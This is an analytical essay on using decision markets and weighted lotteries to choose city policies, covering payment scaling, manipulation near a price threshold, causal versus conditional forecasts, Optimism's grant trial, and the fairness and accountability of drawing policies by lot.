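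Chen and colleagues found that a payment rule can give traders an incentive to report honestly if and only if every option has some chance of adoption, whatever the final prices are. To see why, suppose two traders agree about 39 plans and disagree about the fortieth, which the city will never adopt. Bets on that plan are always void, so their disagreement can't affect what either expects to earn from any given report. No payment rule can then make each of them strictly better off reporting their own view.

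If every option has some chance of being drawn, the city can restore honest incentives by dividing each payment by the chance of drawing that option. The table shows this for a forecast correction that would earn $100 on average in an ordinary prediction market. The last column assumes that the city subsidizes trading and could lose at most $10,000 on each market before payments are scaled up.

| Chance of adoption | Average profit, unscaled | Average payment if adopted, scaled | Average profit, scaled | City's largest possible loss |
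|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $1,000 | $100 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $1 | $10,000 | $100 | $1,000,000 |

With scaling, the trader's average profit is the same at either chance, so the trader gains nothing by making a plan more or less likely to win. The same multiplier applies to losses. A trader who could lose $100 in an ordinary market could lose $10,000 on a plan with a 1 percent chance, and would probably have to deposit that sum for ten years. The city's largest possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) raises the same problem, and the more basic one that the city must sometimes adopt a plan that traders expect to do worse.

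The result also covers only traders who care solely about average profit, consider each trade separately and have no other stake in the decision. Someone who trades repeatedly may still mislead other traders early on and profit from their mistakes later.

### Prices around the bar

A threshold lottery removes much of the temptation to distort prices, even without scaling. If both developers meet the manager's threshold, each has a 50 percent chance of the job, and the expert expects half the usual profit from correcting A's price. Pushing B's price down gains the expert nothing unless it falls below the threshold. Traders have no reason to distort the price of a plan that is well above $41, because its chance of being chosen doesn't depend on its exact price.

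However, a plan's chance of being drawn drops from 10 percent to zero at the bar, which breaks the condition for honest incentives. Suppose a plan trades at $42, and one trader knows it would reduce mean income to $38,000. Selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by $1. If the trader stops just above $41, the average selling price is $41.50, and each contract earns $3.50 if the city draws the plan. The expected profit is 10 percent of $3,500, or $350. If the trader keeps selling towards $38, the plan drops off the pass list and the bets are void, so the profit is zero.

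So the trader stops trading when the price nears the threshold, and a plan that should have fallen below it keeps the same chance of being drawn as the best plan on the list. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the price would then settle just above the new one.

Prices below the bar are unreliable for a different reason. Anyone can push them down at no cost as long as the plan stays off the pass list. Other traders can profit by buying a good plan back above the bar, but not if the push comes in the last minute before closing. Removing one rival from a list of ten raises each remaining plan's chance only from 10 to 11 percent, but the gain is much larger when the list is short.

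The sponsors of bad plans have a stronger motive to manipulate the market, which Chen and colleagues deliberately leave out of their model. Suppose a developer would earn $50 million from a plan that has a one-in-ten chance of being drawn, and has to overpay by $2 million to keep its price above the bar. Without scaling, the developer loses the $2 million only if the city draws the plan, and the $50 million then easily covers it. With scaling, the developer loses $20 million if the plan is drawn, or $2 million on average. The average gain is $5 million, so the developer still profits on average unless other traders sell enough contracts to make the manipulation more expensive.

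### A small chance for every plan

The city can restore the condition for honest incentives by also giving plans below the bar a small chance of being drawn. For example, it could draw from all 40 plans with probability 10 percent and from the pass list otherwise. Each plan below the bar would then have a 0.25 percent chance, and the city would multiply payments on it by 400. With scaled payments, the trader in the earlier example has a reason to keep selling, because the expected profit is $3,500 from stopping at $41 and $8,000 from selling down to $38.

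Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest chance a budget allows by dividing the largest unscaled payment on an option by the budget. With $10,000 at stake in each market, the city's choices look like this:

| Chance of each plan below the bar | Chance of each plan above it | Chance of adopting any plan from below | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.7% | 3% | $10 million |
| 0.25% | 9.25% | 7.5% | $4 million |
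| 1% | 7% | 30% | $1 million |

In their own design, the top option gets all the probability left over after these minimum chances. With a $4 million budget, the top-priced plan would win 90.25 percent of the time, which is close to always choosing the top-ranked plan. A city worried about hidden failures should instead share the leftover probability across the pass list, as in the table. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders need only trust that every option has a chance, so the city doesn't have to publish the exact odds beforehand.

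Giving the lower plans small chances slightly improves Taylor's bound. In the middle row, no plan is more than 3.7 times as likely to be adopted as in a draw from the whole pool, compared with four times in the threshold lottery. But that bound is relative to the pool, and the bar also protects the city from harm that traders can see. If one of the 30 lower plans would obviously bankrupt the city, the threshold lottery would never adopt it, but it would have one chance in 400 in the middle row.

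The city would also have to adopt whichever plan is drawn. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who hires the slower developer because of a random draw is "simply not credible". If traders expect the council to cancel any draw that selects a plan below the bar, those plans have no real chance of being adopted, and the incentive problem returns.

It is probably better to remove unacceptable plans through a legal and financial review before the markets open. The city can then give every remaining plan a real chance of being chosen without risking an obvious disaster. If ten plans pass the review, the city could give a 30 percent chance to each of the three with the highest prices and split the last 10 percent evenly among the other seven. Each plan would have at least a 1.4 percent chance, and none would have more than three times its chance in an even draw. The review has to be good, however,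 because prices can no longer exclude a plan completely.

Honest incentives improve only the forecast of the welfare measure, so the redevelopment plan would still trade at $42.80.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A price can also mislead the city about income even when traders bet honestly. It forecasts income if the city adopts a plan, but the decision to adopt it may be a sign of something else that affects income. Suppose the council would close a tram line only if its finances were much worse than it had admitted. Traders would then expect low incomes after a closure, even if the closure itself did no harm. The city needs to know how closing the line would change incomes, which is a causal question, but the price is only a conditional forecast.

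*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, made this objection to futarchy in general terms. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem remains even if the prices alone decide. In one example, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. A trader should pay more for coin B, even though coin A is more likely to land heads, because if B turns out to be the tails coin, other traders will sell it and the buyer will get a refund.

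Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market. Participants bid coin B far above coin A, but the organizer revealed B's nature 24 hours before closing, and the prices were right by the close. Dynomight described a second version in which the error can last to the end. On any day, the organizer is equally likely to reveal B's nature or to close the market, so there is a 50 percent chance that the market closes before the reveal.

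Suppose B has the higher price. Bets on B are void only if the organizer reveals before the market closes that B is a tails coin, which has a 20.5 percent chance. The bets count in the other 79.5 percent of cases, and B lands heads in 59 percent of all cases, so the fair price is 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. If the market closes without a reveal, the organizer flips B even though A has the better chance of heads. A bar of 65 cents would let B through but not A.

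Dynomight also proved a theorem that applies to a bar. Suppose all bets are void if a plan's final price is below $41. Two traders agree that the plan has an even chance of finishing above the bar, and that it would then lead to a mean income of $44,000. If it finishes below the bar, the first trader thinks it would have led to $40,000, and the second thinks $20,000. Their overall forecasts are $42,000 and $32,000, yet the contract is worth the same to both. No payout formula can make it worth different amounts to them, because every bet is void in the cases where they disagree.

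Hanson accepts that prices in both coin examples are badly biased but considers the flaw minor. The bias arises only if new information emerges after traders set the price and before the decision. He says he has considered this problem since he first proposed decision markets in 1999, and he suggests several ways to avoid it. The city can let officials with inside information trade, announce the decision time clearly and decide on prices from just before that time. If it doesn't know when it will decide, it can hold a new market before each possible date and include waiting as an option.

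In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson tried to estimate how often the problem matters. He built a case in which traders know only the likely range of a company's value with and without its chief executive, while the board knows the exact figures. The price conditional on keeping the executive is higher than the price conditional on dismissal, even though the traders' information favours dismissal. He chose this as a worst case and found the bias rare across other patterns of correlation.

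Hanson's reply is convincing for a city that can fix the closing time, decide immediately and keep no secrets from traders. Dynomight is right that the prices need those conditions, and a real council would often break them. A lottery is also more sensitive to the bias than choosing the top-ranked plan. A commenter on Dynomight's post argued that the bias mainly distorts the prices of options unlikely to win, so the top choice may still be right. But a threshold lottery compares every price with the bar, so an inflated price can put a bad plan on the pass list even if the top-ranked plan is correct.

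### How far a draw removes the bias

A genuine draw removes the bias that comes from officials' motives. Suppose the council would choose to close the tram line only if it were in secret financial trouble. A closure it chose would then be evidence of that trouble, but a closure drawn by a machine would not. This works only if the council has to accept the result, because a council that can veto the draw reveals some of what it privately knows whenever it lets a plan go ahead.

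The bias in the coin example remains under the draw, because the bar still voids bets on a coin that turns out to land tails. It disappears if every option has a chance of being chosen and the payments are scaled. When traders learn that coin B always lands tails, bets on it still have a small chance of counting, with correspondingly large losses. The scaling exactly offsets the low chance, so the fair price returns to 59 cents. This arrangement corrects both the traders' incentives and the selection bias, as long as only the prices and the draw determine the result.

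Hanson also proposed a version in which the city rolls two dice and chooses a plan at random only if both show a one (a 1/36 chance). Traders can make bets that count only in that case, and the prices of those bets reflect the plans' causal effects. With 40 plans, each would have a 1/1,440 chance of being chosen at random, so payments would need to be multiplied by 1,440. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* defends futarchy with a similar scheme that randomizes whether bets count. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be a sign of.) A commenter there points out that this works only if the decision-maker agrees to it; someone who wants to forecast the result of being sued, for example, can't make the other side roll dice.

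Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes the city would otherwise adopt. Rejecting a good change does less harm than adopting a bad one, and the random rejections should give reliable forecasts of what happens without the change. A reader objected that the market would have to count only those random rejections, since the city also rejects plans for other reasons. A lottery among ten passing plans already rejects each one nine times in ten. But the city then adopts another plan instead, so these rejections don't show how it would do under its present policy unless the draw includes blank tickets, which adopt no plan.

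### Optimism's trial

Optimism, an organisation that runs a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain, tried a simple form of futarchy on its grants and reported the results in *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*. Forecasters and the organisation's Grants Council each picked five projects from the same 22, with up to 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens available per project. The score was the forecast rise, between March and June 2025, in a project's total value locked (the value of the assets its users had deposited).

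The forecasters used play money, and Optimism promised token rewards for the best of them. After the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades. The leading projects were as follows:

| Project | Forecast rise | Forecasters' rank | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 |
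| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | Below 10 |
| Silo | $41.2 million | 6 | 8 |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 |

The forecasters' five picks gained about $32.5 million more than the council's top five. The difference came mainly from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. The forecasters picked the two best performers but also the worst project that either group chose. Their first choice, Rocket Pool, stayed at zero. Optimism thinks some people confused deposits in the project itself with the wider use of its token.

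The prices were also far too high. The five forecasts total $239 million, while a commenter on the results put the actual rise at about $31 million. Optimism suggests that play money gave forecasters no reason to avoid inflating their forecasts, and that participating projects may have tried to influence the result. These prices would have been of little use for setting an absolute threshold, although the ranking did identify some of the best projects.

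A follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, tested whether the grants caused the growth. It compared projects on either side of the funding line, where the fifth and sixth had almost identical forecasts. The grants at first appeared to have a significant effect, but the effect disappeared once the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth. A project that would have grown anyway can get a high forecast without needing the grant. To select projects by the effect of a grant, the forecasters would have had to predict each project's growth both with and without one. A city choosing among plans has less of this problem, because all its markets forecast the same city's income, so the plan with the highest causal forecast also has the largest effect.

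If Optimism had drawn five winners from the ten projects with the highest forecasts, the chance of funding Rocket Pool would have fallen from 100 to 50 percent. But the chance of funding Balancer & Beets, which produced most of the forecasters' advantage, would have fallen by the same amount. The trial can't show which effect matters more over many rounds, since the comparison depends on three projects from each side. It also can't show whether a market avoids hidden failures, because Optimism measured success by the same number that forecasters were trying to predict. The commenter suggested random selection from the list as a better control than the council, which he said had received little information about the projects. Optimism replied that the council could have run its own application process.

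The Uniswap Foundation launched a pilot in July 2025 with the same market operator, Butter. The foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets* describes a plan for two grants of $450,000 each. Optimism expected that the pilot would not be limited to play money.

### One policy for the whole city

A research funder can treat its lottery winners as a portfolio. If nine of the 86 proposals in New Zealand's Explorer draws had been failures, about six of the 56 grants would have gone to them on average. A city that draws one plan from ten, one of which is a failure, has nearly the same average failure rate, but because it adopts only one plan, a failure would affect every resident.

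The harm also reaches people who never took part. A researcher who loses a draw can apply elsewhere, and the main loss from a failed project is its budget. But residents can't decline the city's policy. The 10,000 people whom the redevelopment plan would drive out might not learn about the market until the demolition begins, and they wouldn't get their homes back if the city drew a better plan the following year.

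A city can often tell that a plan is irreversible even if it can't tell whether the plan is harmful. It can know that rebuilding demolished housing would take years without predicting the effects of the redevelopment. The city could therefore require plans in the draw to be reversible as well as priced above the bar, and leave irreversible plans to an ordinary public decision. That rule would exclude the redevelopment plan but admit a bus line that the city could cancel after a year. It would also exclude some good plans, such as a new sewer system, and it wouldn't prevent temporary harm.

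For plans that can work on a small scale, the city could use the draw to choose which one to try in one district. It could then run trials of several plans at once and look for effects that the income forecast omits. But a trial produces new information after the original prices are set and before the citywide decision, and this sequence biases conditional forecasts. The city would therefore need to open a new market after the trial, make the trial's results available to all traders, and include ending the plan as an option.

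## Whether a draw is fair and whether people accept it

If a machine picks a city's policy by lot, residents who lose their homes because of it will want to know why the city left the choice to chance. A common answer is that lotteries are fair. Most philosophers who have defended that answer were thinking of people competing for something scarce, such as a kidney or a school place, and only some of their arguments apply to policies.

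### Equal claims to a scarce good

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires choosing at random among candidates for a good that only some of them can have, and argued that utilitarianism doesn't adequately answer this. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, sets out the theory that grew from this work. In this theory, a person has a claim to a good when a reason to give it to them is also a duty owed to them. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so it depends entirely on how people fare compared with one another.

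If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the perfectly fair course is to give it to neither. But that would waste the kidney, and the benefit of saving someone outweighs the unfairness. A lottery is less fair than withholding the kidney, because only one patient gets it, but fairer than choosing a patient without a lottery, because both have the same chance.

Piller reads Broome as saying that the draw partly satisfies the demand for fairness but leaves the loser's claim to the kidney unmet. Piller argues that several commentators, including the political theorist Peter Stone, misread Broome as saying that a chance at the kidney partly satisfies the claim itself. The same is true of the residents who lose their homes. They haven't received a share of anything just because the machine might have drawn one of nine other plans. In *Taming Chance* (1987), Elster likewise denies that expected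 welfare is any kind of good.

When claims are unequal, Broome suggests a weighted lottery in which stronger claims get better chances. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with a case in which one person needs a medicine to stay alive and another needs it to save a little finger. He sees no reason to give the second person even a one-in-a-thousand chance. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't require a lottery there, because giving the medicine to the person with the much stronger claim is fairer than risking that the other person gets it. Weighted lotteries suit claims that are nearly equal.

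The argument that a draw is fair works best when applied to the people a policy would benefit. If four districts need a bus line equally and the city can afford only one, no option except building none treats them more equally than a draw. The argument is weaker for policies and their sponsors. A city owes nothing to a policy, and it may owe the sponsor a hearing under the same rules as everyone else, but not a one-in-ten chance of adoption.

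The redevelopment plan is different because 10,000 people have a claim to stay in their homes. The draw doesn't spread the risk of eviction among the city's residents, since the same 10,000 people lose their homes whenever the city draws the plan. If the city knew about the evictions, Broome's theory would give it a reason to reject the plan rather than include it in a lottery. The better defence of the draw is that top-ranked selection would certainly have adopted the plan.

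### Keeping reasons out

Stone defends lotteries because they keep reasons out of a decision. An official who may choose freely between equal candidates can favour a friend or take a bribe, and a draw prevents both. In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders similarly prefers a lottery to an auction for people with equal claims because it excludes unjust influences. Elster argues that police who can't prosecute every known offender should pick at random or in order of arrival, so that officers can't pursue grudges or sell favours.

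This argument also applies to policies because it concerns the people who choose rather than the options. Once the pass list is final, a developer gains nothing by lobbying the council to prefer one passing plan to another. But the draw also excludes good reasons, so a councillor who learns the next day that the redevelopment plan would empty a neighbourhood can't act on that knowledge. The developer will also start lobbying earlier, to get the plan onto the list.

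Stone also restricts lotteries to equal claims. According to Piller, Stone holds that impartiality requires giving the good to anyone with a stronger claim. This requirement resembles ex post validity, the rule against passing over a clear leader. A city that draws lots despite a clear lead therefore can't rely on Stone's argument unless it can explain why it distrusts the lead.

### Close decisions

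Elster thinks people resist lotteries because they don't like to admit that they have run out of reasons. He writes, "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason." A panel that spends an afternoon trying to choose between two equally good applications is performing such a ritual.

One objection is that people who leave such choices to chance abdicate moral responsibility. Elster answers that it can be rational to stop deliberating. Patients may die while a committee compares their needs, and the comparison uses money that could have paid for treatment. He sees merit in forming a pool of people who meet minimal qualifications and drawing from it, with weighted chances if necessary. He thinks this makes selection much fairer with little loss of efficiency, though he grants that choosing research proposals on merit does somewhat better than chance.

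The statistician's version of the argument goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who proposed a weighted lottery for civil service posts in the late 1880s. Avin describes how Boyle developed it in 1998, using the exam that once decided which British eleven-year-olds went to grammar school. The schools had places for 25 percent of children, and Boyle put the exam's total error rate at 26 percent. He would admit the top 5 percent outright, reject the bottom 55 percent and divide the rest into four bands for a lottery. He would start with the lowest band, keep three quarters of it at random, add the next band, keep three quarters of the combined group, and repeat this up to the highest band. A child's chance of a place is then about 75 percent in the highest band, 56 and 42 percent in the middle two, and 32 percent in the lowest.

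Boyle's critics pointed out that if the exam's error is random, the child with the higher score is still more likely to be the better pupil. Every child also faced the same risk of a bad day, so the exam already contains a fair lottery. Boyle replied that above some level, higher scores may stop predicting achievement, and that the exam misses some valuable traits. His reply resembles Taylor's worry that scores fail at the top, but his design admits the top scorers without a draw.

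Elster's argument has the same limit. It supports a draw between options that are too close to separate, but the redevelopment plan has a clear lead.

### Screening before the draw

Florence began combining screening with lots in 1328. A committee voted on the eligible citizens, and the names of those who won two thirds of the votes went into bags. Every two months, officials drew names from the bags to fill the republic's chief governing body. After the Medici family came to power in 1434, its allies had the officials hand-pick a few reliable names for the bags. The draws continued, but the choice of names now largely determined who was selected.

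Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, makes a similar complaint about today's research lotteries, which he calls "decaf lotteries". If experts screen the proposals first, their biases determine who enters the draw. Researchers still spend time writing proposals and reading other people's, and senior academics keep their power over junior ones. He cites a study of the European Research Council's grants for early-career researchers that found a major penalty against risky proposals. The study traced part of the penalty to the first stage, when panel members screen many applications from a short summary and a CV.

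Roumbanis wants to abolish grant proposals. In his sketch, the government pays 60 to 70 percent of its funding for research and higher education directly to universities and distributes the rest by a pure lottery. A simple program uses university records to check eligibility, such as whether a person has a PhD. Established professors can't enter, and winners have to wait two or three years before entering again. He cites an estimate that Swedish researchers spend 10 to 20 percent of their research time writing proposals, and his lottery would save all of that time.

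Defenders of partial lotteries think some screening is unavoidable. The philosopher Jamie Shaw, whom Roumbanis quotes, considers it obvious that a lottery without any judgement can't guide science funding. Avin proposes a screen meant to do less damage. The funder would ask for short proposals and sort them by how similar projects turned out in the past. It would reject only proposals of "known low merit" and tell the applicants which past projects it had relied on. Proposals of unknown merit would enter the draw, so reviewers would have no grounds to reject an unusual idea they couldn't classify. Avin would prefer a full lottery if its winners did no worse, because he thinks it would cost less and be fairer.

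Roumbanis is right that a draw can't remove a bias that has already shaped the pass list. But his alternative moves the screening to university hiring, since everyone in his lottery already holds a university post. He accepts that the people who make appointments would bear more responsibility. A city has no such earlier screening for policies. If it drew from everything submitted, a sponsor could easily improve its odds by submitting nine copies of the same plan. Avin's rule is also risky for a city, because it lets in the very plans whose effects nobody can predict.

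### What applicants and the public think

Liu and colleagues sent a survey to 325 applicants to the New Zealand lottery and received 126 replies. Of those who replied, 63 percent found a lottery acceptable for the Explorer Grants and 25 percent did not. For other kinds of grant, 40 percent were in favour and 37 percent against. People who had won funding were more favourable, so the figures may partly reflect who had done well.

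The University of Leeds tried a middle-band lottery in 2023 to distribute money for improving its research culture. Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, report that pairs of reviewers gave each application a yes or no on six criteria. Of 26 new applications, 14 failed and six passed on every criterion and won outright. Another six missed one criterion and went into a draw, but the remaining money covered only one of them. The university then asked applicants, reviewers and the moderators who settled reviewers' disagreements whether its reasons for using a lottery had convinced them:

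| Answer | Applicants | Reviewers | Moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all convinced | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Somewhat | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Totally | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The moderators all came from the team that ran the scheme, and one answered twice. Only 12 of 31 applicants replied, so the percentages mean little. Two of the four applicants who were not at all convinced had won funding. None of the applicants whose result is listed beside their answer had lost in the draw itself, so those answers leave out the people with the most reason to resent it. Three of the 12 said the lottery had put them off applying, and seven said it had made no difference.

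The objections were more about justification than odds. One applicant wrote that "Funding bodies should be able to justify their decisions, not leave them to chance." A reviewer found it "really dissatisfying and wrong" that the draw had picked weaker proposals over the reviewer's favourites. Another applicant was glad to know that a rejection might be due to luck. Colleagues also told Davies and Ingram that losing a draw is easier to accept than losing on quality, but frustrating because it leaves nothing to improve.

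The public can be harder to persuade when a lottery affects their families. Saunders reports considerable public outcry when Brighton and Hove in England began allocating school places by lot.

No survey seems to have asked residents about drawing a city's policy by lot. The nearest evidence is about attitudes to randomized experiments. In 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants, who judged either a single policy or a randomized comparison of two. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and prints it on their badges, hangs it on the wall as a poster, or assigns patients at random to one or the other. People often objected to the random trial even though they accepted either policy when the director imposed it on everyone.

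Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that averages can create this pattern without anyone disliking randomization. Suppose half the public rates the badge 5 and the poster 2, and the other half does the reverse, so each policy averages 3.5. If people judge a trial by whichever policy they like less, everyone gives it a 2. The trial's average rating is then well below that of either policy, although nobody rates it lower than the policy they like less.

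If they are right, a lottery's acceptance depends on its least popular option, and long pass lists will be unpopular. Suppose each resident has a 10 percent chance of finding any given plan unacceptable, independently of the other plans. With two plans in the draw, 19 percent of residents object to at least one, and with ten plans, 65 percent do. The list that best protects the city against a hidden failure would then be the hardest to defend in public. But an experiment gives different people different policies, while a city's lottery gives everyone the same one, so residents might react quite differently.

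### Draws that officials can repeat

A draw limits each plan's chance of winning only if the first result stands. If officials can quietly repeat the draw until the plan they favor wins, a plan with a one-in-ten chance in each draw wins 19 percent of the time with two attempts, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. This is true even if every draw is random.

Leeds planned to repeat its draw if the result raised concerns about bias. Davies and Ingram (2023) explain in *A partially randomised approach to internal funding allocation* that the team checked the winners' gender, race, disability and career stage afterwards, but never repeated the draw. The rule had a decent purpose, but using it would have changed the odds. If two of the six teams in the draw had belonged to a group whose win would trigger a repeat, their chances of winning would have fallen from 17 percent each to zero,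 and the other four teams' chances would have risen to 25 percent each.

People are also poor judges of whether a draw is biased. Elster cites an experiment in which 20 marbles are distributed at random among five children. Subjects thought an even split of four marbles each was less likely than a split of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3, but the even split is 25 percent more likely. Officials who redraw whenever a result looks wrong will often reject a fair one.

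A funder that wants to help certain applicants can give them better odds, set in advance. According to Elster, Georgia's 1832 land lottery gave each citizen one chance, but two to favoured groups such as orphans, veterans of the Revolutionary War and heads of families. People who disagreed with those weights could see what they were.

Vetoing the drawn plan does less harm than repeating the draw, provided the city then keeps its present policy. Suppose the council would veto three of the ten plans. If the city draws again after each veto, the other seven plans have a 14 percent chance each. If it keeps its present policy instead, they stay at 10 percent, and there is a 30 percent chance of no change. Keeping the present policy therefore holds every plan to at most a 10 percent chance, while the council can still stop a plan that turns out late to be disastrous. It also gives councillors less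 reason to veto a plan merely because they hope for a different winner. In a decision market, though, any veto power brings back the problem that officials reveal private knowledge when they let a plan proceed.

The rules for the highest scores can change too. In their 2023 report, Davies and Ingram write that applications meeting all six criteria entered the draw first, though in the end there was enough money to fund them all without one. In their 2025 paper, they describe such applications as winning automatically. With less money, the best applications would have faced a lottery under the first version but been guaranteed funding under the second. An institution should put this rule in writing, along with the bar for entering the draw, before it sees the applications.

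### A draw that outsiders can check

Leeds recorded an explanation and demonstration of its draw, which used a short program and a spreadsheet. A recording helps, but it can't rule out that someone ran the program beforehand. Avin recommends holding the draw in public with a selection mechanism open to scrutiny.

Participants can rig a draw. Elster retells how Darius and his rivals agreed that the Persian empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place. Darius had arranged for his horse to meet a mare there. To prevent manipulation, Elster suggests using an event that has already happened but that nobody involved knows about. To guard against inside knowledge, he suggests letting one person propose the event and another decide which result goes with which option.

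A careless draw can be as unfair as a rigged one. In the American draft lottery of 1940, the first 2,400 draws from 9,000 numbers included none between 300 and 600, which would practically never happen if the numbers were well mixed. A faulty list can also make a draw unfair, even if the drawing itself is done properly. A court case over jury selection in Atlantic City revealed a list with about 180,000 names for 130,000 eligible people, so nearly 40 percent of them had two chances of being picked.

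A city could guard against most of this with a procedure like the following:

1. Before anyone submits a plan, publish the bar, the odds, the rule for near-copies, the minimum length of the pass list and the grounds for a veto.
2. After the review, publish the pass list with a number from 0 to 9 beside each of the ten plans, and allow a week for objections.
3. Name in advance one future draw of a public numbers game that picks a digit from 0 to 9. The plan with that digit wins.
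4. If the public draw fails or the council vetoes the winner, follow the rule published in the first step.

Anyone can then check the result with a newspaper. City officials can't repeat the draw without everyone noticing, and they can't arrange the numbers to suit the result because it isn't known yet. The week for objections also lets people point out that a plan would demolish their homes. The procedure can't show whether the reviewers were honest when they made the list. To check that, the city would have to publish the reviewers' reasons for passing or rejecting each plan, or have a second group review a sample.

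### Who answers for a harmful policy

Suppose the city draws the sixth-ranked plan and it does serious harm, when the top-ranked plan would have been fine. The officials may be tempted to blame luck, because nobody chose the sixth-ranked plan over the top-ranked one.

Elster, following Thomas Gataker's 1619 treatise on lots, describes a lottery as an intentional choice to let an unintentional mechanism decide. The officials who make that choice have to answer for it and for the list they draw from. A plan belongs on the pass list only if the council would be ready to defend adopting it. If the sixth-ranked plan had a flaw that a competent reviewer should have caught, the reviewers who passed it are at fault, just as they would be if it had ranked first. The council also has to explain why it distrusted its ranking enough to set it aside, and that explanation is much more convincing if the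 council wrote it before the draw.

Even a well-designed lottery will look bad in individual cases. Suppose the top-ranked plan fails 10 percent of the time and each of the other nine fails 3 percent of the time. Over 100 decisions, always choosing the top-ranked plan produces ten failures on average. Drawing from all ten with equal chances produces 3.7, of which 2.7 come from lower-ranked plans. If failures are independent, the top-ranked plan would have worked in about 2.4 of those cases. So in nearly two thirds of the lottery's failures, critics can truthfully point to a higher-scoring plan that would have worked. They can't see the failures that the lottery avoided, because the city never adopted those plans.

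An elected council will feel this difference in blame strongly. After a disaster, it can easily defend having followed the top score, since any other official would have done the same. A council that draws lots is blamed for choosing that method, and may drop it after the first bad result even if it is working. An outside body could keep the scores and later compare failure rates, but with one decision a year that would take decades.

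Residents who lose from a drawn policy shouldn't have to wait for compensation, because the city knowingly left that harm to chance. The city could set aside the money before it holds the draw. Compensation wouldn't give 10,000 people their neighbourhood back, but the council would have to put a price on harms that its income forecast leaves out.
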